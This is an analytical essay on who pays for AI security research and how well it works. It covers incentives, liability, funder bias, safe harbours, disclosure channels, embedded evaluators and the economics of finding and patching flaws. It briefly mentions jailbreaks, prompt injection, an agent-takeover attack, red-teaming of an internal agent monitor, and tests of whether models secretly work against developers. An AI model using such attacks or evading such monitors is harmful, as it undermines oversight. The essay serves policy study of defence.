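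The result depends on how much an early release is worth. If releasing early took only $1 million from the rival, each company would do better to test, whatever the other did. Anderson was writing about operating systems and word processors, which customers found hard to replace. Many businesses can switch between language models more easily, which should reduce the gain from releasing first. Companies also accept some delays. OpenAI, for example, paused training for two weeks, although this was after the break-in at Hugging Face.

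A company without rivals may also release too early. Wynne Lam's *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (2015) models a single software vendor that can spend on preventing attacks and on finding and fixing bugs. Each kind of spending can partly replace the other, so a vendor that can fix problems later is more likely to release a less secure first version. Slowing the race between AI developers would not remove this incentive. A developer that plans its releases as if it could patch a model like ordinary software will tend to release too soon.

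### When companies may spend too much

Companies can also spend too much on some kinds of security. Kobayashi contrasts security information with private protection such as locks and safes. Owners who don't coordinate may buy too much private protection in total, because a better lock can just send the burglar next door.

In *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security* (2010), Woohyun Shim finds a similar split between types of attack. Protection against viruses and other untargeted attacks also helps other companies, so each company spends too little on it. Protection against targeted attacks such as hacking harms other companies, so each spends too much. In a 2013 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which Lam cites, this harm arises because attackers choose their targets, so a company that spends more on security shifts attacks onto others.

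The evidence for overspending is weaker than the theory. Shim found in Korean business surveys from 2007 and 2008 that firms facing targeted attacks invested less in security than firms facing untargeted ones. That does not look like overspending, but comparing two groups of firms cannot show whether either spent more than was best for society.

The theory suggests that, for AI companies, the kind of security spending matters as much as the amount. If a filter protects one company's chatbot, a fraudster may switch to another company's, while a published method for building better filters can help both companies. A company with a large security budget could therefore still spend too much on its own filters and too little on research that other companies can use.

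Economists who study markets as a process of discovery doubt that companies left alone will spend too little on security. They point out that perfect security is impossible and that some protection costs more than it is worth, so attacks do not show that spending is too low. They also regard an unsolved security problem as a chance to profit by solving it. The large payment card companies, for example, agreed on joint security standards in 2004, and the body that runs them can fine or expel members that fail to protect card data.

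Card companies had a strong reason to act, because fraud threatened customers' confidence in their product. Businesses that buy AI agents can put similar pressure on developers, and other companies can make money by selling tests and filters. Protecting people who aren't customers of any of these companies is much less profitable. Market pressure also takes time to work, and a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon could do irreversible harm before companies fix the problem.

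### Which remedy fits which cause

The main proposals for making companies spend more are liability, mandatory testing, levies and insurance. Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes others. A levy can either charge companies for insecurity or collect money for shared research.

| Remedy | Harm to outsiders | Defences that rivals can use for free | Buyers who cannot judge security | Race to release |
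|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Yes, if victims can trace the harm to the company | No | Partly, because it works like a guarantee | Partly, because an unsafe release costs more |
| Mandatory testing | Partly, up to the required standard | Only if companies share what they learn | Yes, if buyers can see and trust the results | Yes, if all rivals must wait |
| Levy on insecurity | Yes, if someone can measure it | No | No | Partly, because an insecure release costs more |
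| Levy for shared research | Only through better defences | Yes | Only if it pays for public tests | No |
| Insurance | Only where the company is liable | Little | Partly, if premiums reflect security | Partly, if insurers require tests before release |

Liability deals most directly with harm to outsiders, as the cash machine example suggests. But Lam shows that full liability can distort how a company spends its money. In her model, expert users can protect themselves once the company has found and disclosed a bug. Their precautions reduce the damages the company has to pay, but the company does not compensate them for their time and trouble. It therefore spends too much on finding bugs and too little on preventing attacks. A minimum security standard combined with partial liability corrects both mistakes.

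This result assumes, among other simplifications, that courts can observe what the company spent and that attackers do not choose their targets strategically. It also applies better to some victims of AI failures than to others. A business can limit what its AI agent may do, which is a reason to leave the business with part of the loss. Someone defrauded with the help of a jailbroken chatbot could not have taken such a precaution, so the argument for sparing the company part of that loss is much weaker.

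Mandatory testing is a better answer to the race, since no company falls behind if they all have to wait. A minimum standard also covers the weakest developers, which matters because people who want to misuse a model can choose which one to use. The value of testing depends on the testers. Anderson describes how European governments, and later the international Common Criteria scheme, let vendors pay for the evaluation of their own products, which gave vendors a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. The scheme did not prove satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases in which Anderson was involved.

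The idea of charging for insecurity goes back at least to 2000. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) describes a proposal by Camp and Wolfram for companies to trade vulnerability credits like carbon credits. AI weaknesses would be hard to count, because one jailbreak may work in 2 attempts out of 100 and have hundreds of variants. A charge for each known flaw would also make the companies that test most thoroughly pay the most. A levy for shared research avoids these problems. In the four-company example, every company would have to contribute, though all of them would depend on whoever spent the money to choose the right project.

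Insurers can make security visible to buyers by testing products, as their laboratories already do for some equipment, and by charging careless companies more. But they need data on losses, which is scarce for AI, and an insured company has less to lose from an attack. In Shim's model, insurance partly corrects overspending against targeted attacks but worsens underspending against untargeted ones. Insurance also covers only losses that the company would otherwise bear, so it gives the company no reason to protect strangers unless the law makes the company liable to them.

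## The view that companies should not control the research they pay for

People who hold this third view accept that companies should pay for research into AI vulnerabilities, and some want them to pay more. They object to a company choosing the question and the tester, and deciding what the public may read. Even a law that makes an AI developer spend more on testing may still let the developer choose its testers, as software vendors could under the Common Criteria scheme.

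### How a funder can avoid bad news

A company that chooses which test results to publish can mislead readers even if every tester is honest. Suppose an attack on its assistant works in 5% of attempts. A tester who makes 50 attempts has about an 8% chance of seeing no successes. If the company commissions ten such tests, there is a 55% chance that at least one will find no successful attacks. If the company publishes only that test, readers will think the assistant is safer than it is.

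The company can also ask about a weakness it has already fixed, or give testers the chatbot but not the agent that can send e-mail. It can hire a firm that hopes for another contract next year. Even researchers whom it doesn't pay may avoid subjects that could lead the company to cut off their access. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that some might study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones for this reason. Their evidence came from informal discussions among people who test AI systems, so it shows that researchers have this worry but not how much research it has changed.

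The temptation is weaker when only the company will read the report. A developer that orders a private test before release usually wants to find the flaws, because they should be cheaper to fix then. But customers, regulators and opposing lawyers can use a published finding.

### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence than AI on what happens when companies pay for research on their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored studies would.

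The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks such as the random assignment of patients, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The difference in results may come from decisions that these checks do not cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of products that already look promising, so the comparison does not prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference.

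Control over publication can distort the record even more. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared medical journals with the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, but the regulator had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

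The comparison with AI holds best for tests that a developer uses to reassure the public, where it may even understate the problem. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because drug companies had to file them with a regulator. AI developers have no general duty to register a test before they run it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a good result was the only one or the best of ten. AI testers also have more freedom in how they design a test, because they choose the prompts, the number of attempts and the system's permissions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that testing systems of several agents adds many more sources of variation than testing a single model.

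The comparison with drug trials is weaker for bug bounties, because a bounty hunter earns money only by showing that the product fails, while the sponsor of a drug trial wants the drug to succeed. A company that wants to avoid bad news has to exclude awkward flaws from the bounty's scope or keep the reports secret.

There is little direct evidence on AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked at computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two major conferences and found that the share with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. Both studies show how common company ties are, but unlike the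 medical reviews, neither compares the findings of researchers with and without them.

Some outsiders publish findings that a developer would not welcome. METR, a US non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with the automation of AI research. In May, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. The case shows that an organisation can depend on a company for access and still criticise it in public, but not how a paid reviewer would have behaved, because METR takes no payment for such work.

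### Permission to test without an invitation

Researchers whom a company has not chosen as testers can still test its public products without asking. But chatbots usually require an account, which the company can close, and only the user and the company see the replies.

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies offer researchers both a legal safe harbour, which protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because a promise not to sue does little for someone whose account is suspended halfway through an experiment. To protect accounts, a company could let trusted universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or it could give suspended researchers an explanation and a proper appeal. None of the seven developers they reviewed gave comprehensive protection.

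In 2022 the US Department of Justice issued guidance that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The guidance is about security flaws, so it may not help someone who studies whether a chatbot produces hateful or false statements.

Since then, legal protection for researchers has improved more than technical protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a safe-harbour framework for AI research. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems, promises not to take legal action over that testing, and exempts researchers from terms of service that would forbid it. The company also agrees to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim over the authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, and the framework covers only systems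 the adopting company owns or controls. The company still has to make sure its software for suspending suspicious accounts can recognise the researchers it has agreed to protect.

### Where the reports go

Researchers who have permission to test AI systems also need a way to report the flaws they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form and rules of conduct for the people who file it. It also calls for developers to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from lawsuits, and for a shared centre to pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw.

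Most companies were far from this in 2025. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* took its 264 vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories. The researchers looked for any way to report a flaw on the vendors' websites, on the main bounty platforms and through general web searches. They then closely read the policies of the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws, and used archived copies to see how those policies had changed.

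Forty-six of the vendors explained which AI reports they would accept, and most of these were companies that build models. Another 115 accepted reports but did not mention AI, and 103 either rejected AI reports or had no channel for reports at all. Policies that took a position on a type of flaw usually accepted it if it was technical. Of the policies that addressed each type, 90% covered model extraction and 71% covered prompt injection, but only 27% covered jailbreaks.

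The researchers also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or false content, which few policies cover. This supports the argument that a company that sets the rules will omit some of what the public cares about. But the incident database probably exaggerates the gap, because it relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and a chatbot's offensive answer is easier to notice than a stolen model. Companies may also handle harmful content through other channels. Google, for example, directs reports of it to separate forms instead of its bounty programme.

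In 2026, Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, an attempt to build part of what the 2025 paper proposed. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that companies had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems they compared let people report anonymously.

A person using FLARE-AI first answers a few questions about the kind of flaw. The form then shows only the relevant fields, between 17 and 30, six of which are compulsory. It also gives guidance on flaws that involve sexual images of children, because a tester who saves such an image, even as evidence, may commit a crime. The reporter can then download the report and handle it alone, or send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and public registries at once.

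A report sent to several recipients is harder for one company to suppress. If a developer ignores it, a coordinating body such as CERT, which has long handled reports of software flaws, still has a copy. But FLARE-AI doesn't give anyone the power to make a developer reply, fix the flaw or share its test results. It also helps only with flaws that outsiders can find with the access they have.

### Confidentiality agreements and invitations

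Testers often need access that a public account doesn't give, such as to a model before its release, a version without its safeguards, or records of how the model behaved inside the company. Only the developer can provide this access, and it normally asks for a confidentiality agreement in return.

METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR (2026) reports that both sides informally understood this review as a check for secrets, and that it did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the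 evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

OpenAI's editing went further in another case. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed, but readers cannot check this because they have only the edited version.

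Confidentiality also makes it harder for evaluators to check one another's work. METR lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs (METR, 2026). This is a sensible way to protect confidential information, but it means other colleagues cannot check the raw results for mistakes, as they ordinarily would in research.

Invitation-only access gives the company influence earlier on. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. Some of this may have been due to a backlog rather than favouritism, but the effect on independence is similar. Researchers who want a future invitation have a reason not to embarrass the company, and researchers who are never invited cannot replicate the work done by those who are.

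The invited testers may also get too little time or information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that limited access to models and short deadlines make external evaluations less rigorous and leave evaluators less sure of their results. Testers who find nothing in a week should report that they had only a week, and confidentiality agreements should at least allow this.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

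In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company for weeks or months without being its employees. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

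But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company computers and office space, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

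On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and with Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi collected the terms each organisation announced. The table compares these terms with two of Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Access | Publication |
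|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with near employee-level access | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
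| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions and records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models and results | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some public findings |

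Most of this work tests whether a model misbehaves on its own rather than whether someone can attack it. The terms still matter for vulnerability research, because a tester looking for jailbreaks or leaks would have to negotiate over the same things. Some of the companies' recent work with outsiders is closer to ordinary red teaming. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

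Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

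OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. Still, OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. Anthropic has come much closer, though so far with only one evaluator.

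Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the episode may make other employees hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

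Some of the new arrangements involve financial ties between evaluators and developers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly. The two firms were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its model Claude. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should do this work.

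OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, which relays a report by The Information. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several AI developers. That makes Goodfire less dependent on any one developer, but it still has little reason to offend any of those it hopes to sell to.

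### What the companies reply

One reason companies give for keeping some control is that they cannot easily tell researchers from abusers. A person who tests whether a chatbot will help to build a weapon sends the same messages as a person who wants the weapon. Suppose 1,000 accounts try this in a month and 20 belong to researchers. If the company exempts everyone who claims to be a researcher from penalties, many of the other 980 will soon make the same claim. This is a good argument against an unconditional safe harbour, but a weaker one against letting universities and non-profits vouch for people, because the company would then have to trust only a few institutions and could drop any that vouched carelessly.

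Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A researcher can often leave out the attack, as the student with the e-mail assistant did. People who disagree about paying for more discovery also disagree about whether the rest still helps attackers. A company can fairly ask a researcher to remove the working attack, but not the conclusion.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from conclusions. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that an evaluator may need material the companies regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a risk. Companies also worry that evaluation staff who work inside one of them will carry its secrets to another. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded in one company from working in another at the same time. Only a handful of small groups do this work, so such a rule could leave some developers without an experienced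 evaluator.

Outsiders can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Every organisation with deep access is another place from which someone could steal a company's secrets, so developers can reasonably insist on strong security. They could set the same security requirements for all evaluators and allow any evaluator that meets them to apply, which would leave less room for favouritism.

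Finally, access takes up staff time, because employees have to answer questions, prepare model versions and check drafts for secrets. A developer with 30 staff may not be able to spare anyone. The argument is less convincing from OpenAI, which assigned more than 250 people to its own security sprint.

### Public money and guaranteed access

A government could pay the testers from taxes or a levy and require developers by law to give them access. Testers would then not depend on developers for income or permission to test. The government would need rules for choosing projects, as any public or pooled fund does.

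Public institutes already do some of this work well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The centre's team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Early access had helped the team understand how the product was built.

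But OpenAI agreed to that access voluntarily. If it had refused, the centre could have tested only what the public could use. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike those examiners, who have a legal right to be there, METR has access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

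METR's position shows how little independent funding can do without such a law. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. The same page lists 15 evaluations since 2023, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The three it did without any company's involvement were all of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

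A legal right of access would be of little use unless it were specific. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not explain what this means in practice. A developer could satisfy a vague rule by offering a finished chatbot for a few days. A stronger rule would specify which model versions and records testers may see, give them enough time, and let them publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

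Even then, the company would know things the testers did not. It runs the models on its own servers and keeps the records, so testers may not know which version or incident to ask about. They would need to interview staff, who would need protection from dismissal for answering. Governments can also lose interest in difficult findings. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and a testing body that answered to him might not have pressed them hard.

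## The view that paying for more discovery is the wrong use of money

Independent testers with public money and a legal right of access would still spend most of their time finding flaws. Some people doubt that AI security needs much more of this work and would rather fund countermeasures, safer designs and faster repairs. They argue that searching may barely reduce the number of flaws that remain, that publishing flaws can help attackers, that companies cannot keep up with the repairs, and that some tests have themselves caused break-ins.

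### Whether searching uses up the flaws

Paying researchers to find a flaw prevents attacks only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the same flaw. If a program has thousands of flaws and an attacker needs just one, removing one changes very little. Eric Rescorla quantified this objection in his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a widely used program and the vendor publishes a fix. Attackers then learn about the flaw and use it against people who have not installed the fix, doing *C* dollars of damage. If the researcher keeps quiet, an attacker finds the flaw independently with probability *p*. In that case, the attacker and his associates exploit it in secret until somebody notices, doing *S* dollars of damage. The vendor then publishes a fix, and the public attacks do *C* dollars of damage as before. Reporting the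 flaw reduces the expected damage only if *p* × (*S* + *C*) is greater than *C*.

If the public attacks cost $10 million and the secret ones $2 million, reporting saves money only when *p* is above 83%. Even if the secret attacks cost as much as the public ones, *p* has to be above 50%.

Rescorla estimated *p* from how quickly the supply of flaws seemed to run out. The larger the share of a program's flaws that people find during its lifetime, the more likely an attacker is to find any particular one. Rescorla grouped flaws from a public database by the year they entered the software. For the years 1997 to 2000, he found a clear decline in discoveries only among flaws introduced in 1999. On the assumptions most favourable to searching, people found half the flaws in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline in the supply at all.

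Rescorla doubted that reporting flaws was worthwhile even in the favourable case, where attackers eventually find every flaw. Keeping quiet would still postpone the damage, and most people prefer a later loss to an earlier one. If future losses are discounted at 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if a flaw that attackers find first does at least 12% more damage than one that researchers find first. Rescorla thought this unlikely, because widespread attacks soon reveal a secret flaw and many users take months to install a fix. He suggested moving some of the effort from finding flaws to faster patching and better recovery from attacks.

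Ozment and Schechter answered him in 2006, in *Milk or Wine*, with more reliable dates for when flaws entered the code. They took these from the complete record of code changes for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They counted 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the first version they examined. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Their statistical model estimated an expected rate of one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws.

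So searching can reduce the supply of flaws, at least in a program whose developers work hard at it, but it takes years. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years, and the model's estimate implies that about 40 were still undiscovered when the study ended. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with age, although their developers did not necessarily write more secure new code.

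Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports may fall because fewer flaws remain or because researchers have lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, Firefox's developer, and found that the number of people contributing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. It is therefore hard to tell whether a change in the number of flaws counted reflects the software or the number of people working on it.

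AI has since changed both parts of this argument. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that advanced models are finding more flaws in code its engineers had already studied closely. This supports Rescorla's case, because an estimate that two-thirds of the flaws are gone may hold only for the search methods that found them. But better tools also weaken his case by making it more likely that two people find the same flaw. In 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that others were often likely to find the bugs he found, and Rescorla replied that this was an open question. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. If attackers use those tools too, *p* may be far higher than Rescorla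 supposed, and reporting a flaw can be worthwhile even if thousands remain.

### Whether a model's weaknesses can run out

The OpenBSD result depends on a given version of ordinary software having a fixed set of flaws, and on repaired flaws usually staying repaired. Both are less true of language models. Someone can reword a jailbreak in countless ways, so it is unclear whether the model has one weakness or many. Retraining can bring an old weakness back, and the next model may arrive before researchers have made much progress on the current one.

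*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to them. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), those attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. A developer that pays $1,000 each for 300 variants of one jailbreak may therefore spend $300,000 and still have a model that is vulnerable to another variant.

The best reply is that a company can learn something general from a single flaw. The confirmation step added after the student's report on the e-mail assistant, for example, would also limit the damage from thousands of prompt injections that nobody has tried yet. In Rescorla's 2004 exchange with readers of a mailing list, Ariel Waissbein argued that the real benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes, builds a theory and finds conclusive solutions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* favours defences that rely on something an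 attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from, over slight improvements to an existing filter.

Rescorla's argument leaves room for this reply, because he directed it at routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. He allowed that research into defences, new kinds of flaw and automatic ways of finding them might well be worthwhile. For AI, this would mean paying well for the first example of a new kind of attack and little for the hundredth, unless developers need many examples to train or test a defence.

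### When publication helps attackers

A fix can reveal a flaw even if the vendor explains nothing, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program. AI makes this faster. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which analyses Microsoft's updates, thinks AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose source code is secret (quoted in Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). He thinks this is why attackers were using fewer flaws that had no fix yet, but he does not think attacks have become rarer overall.

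Customers then have to install the fix before attackers work out how to use the flaw. However, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) suggested that ordinary users might wait a few days, because patches can make a system unstable and a huge batch probably raises the risk. Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026) describes an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about a hundred others warned that the time to patch flaws is shrinking.

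In Rescorla's formula, publication favours defenders when attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, when secret attacks would do a lot of damage, or when a fix reaches users quickly enough to keep *C* small. The last condition is easier to meet with a hosted chatbot, because the developer can change the model on its own servers, for every user at once, before anyone publishes. Customers have nothing to install, and attackers get no patch to study. If this cuts the cost of public attacks in the earlier example from $10 million to $200,000, reporting is worthwhile once *p* is above 9%, instead of 83%. Rescorla noted that the answer might change if vendors could fix flaws without disclosing them.

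*C* is larger for a hosted model than this example suggests, because a published attack may still work occasionally if the fix is incomplete, and it may also succeed against competitors' models that have not been fixed. Both risks are reasons to delay publication or leave out the working attack, as coordinated disclosure usually allows.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so the effect of publishing a vulnerability depends on who is running the copies. Publication helps a business whose assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, because the business can switch to a newer version, add a filter or remove the assistant's permission to send e-mail. But someone who keeps an old copy to get dangerous instructions will not install a fix, so a published jailbreak will keep working on that copy.

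Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may do little extra harm, since a person with full control of the model can often retrain it to stop refusing. Publication does more harm if the same jailbreak works on hosted models that they cannot retrain. Either way, testing is most valuable to the developer of an open-weight model before release, when it can still fix the model or decide not to release it, and a bounty that opens on launch day is too late to inform that decision.

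People who favour publication also argue that embarrassment forces companies to build safer products. Rescorla found no good data to support this, and some anecdotes of vendors that were embarrassed and did not change. A stronger argument is that customers cannot protect themselves from a weakness nobody has told them about. But they usually need to know which permissions to remove, and they can learn that without seeing the attack.

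### Whether repair can keep up

Microsoft's monthly security updates show how quickly discovery can grow. *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219 flaws in Microsoft's own products. September's total was 974, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft patches a record 974 flaws, and two are already under attack*, which takes the figure from the company's release notes.

| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Source |
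|---|---|---|
| March | 79 | TechRadar |
| April | 167 | TechRadar |
| June | 219 | Microsoft |
| July | 570 | Krebs on Security |
| August | about 620 | Ars Technica |
| September | 974 | The Next Web |
| October | 1,413 | Otto |
| November | 1,094 | Otto |

The sources sometimes differ, most of all for August, for which TechRadar gives 400, but the rise is so steep that these differences matter little. Microsoft attributed the growth in May to better automation, more outside researchers and wider use of AI, and said it had not changed its criteria for deciding which flaws need a fix.

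These figures support the bottleneck argument less than they seem to. They count repairs, and Microsoft made almost 14 times as many in November as in March, so its engineers worked faster than before. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it is catching up or falling behind without knowing how many flaws are still unrepaired. The increase does mean more work for customers, who have to test and install the fixes. Microsoft told them to prioritise fixes by exposure and impact instead of by the raw count, and to expect more emergency updates.

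Most of the extra flaws may not matter to most customers. When the fixes came out, attackers were already using only two of September's flaws and one of November's. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop that AI-assisted discovery was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". Even if he and the other critics are right about the average flaw, the programme could still be worth the money if one of the thousand would have caused a disaster.

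One hope is that AI can write the repairs too. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,480 patches that one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model wrote for six recent flaws in open-source software. The researchers varied the tools and instructions, and deliberately included some wrong information about a flaw's cause or fix. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the published fix.

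Only 26.0% of the remaining patches fixed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. Accurate information raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, and wrong information cut it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that worked were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code instead of removing the danger.

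An attempt at a fix cost $2.11 with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's. At the average success rate, a company needs about four attempts to get one clean fix, which cost roughly $8 to $11 in total. Finding out which of the four is clean is the expensive part. Anthropic similarly told 1Password that the industry now generates patches faster than it can verify them.

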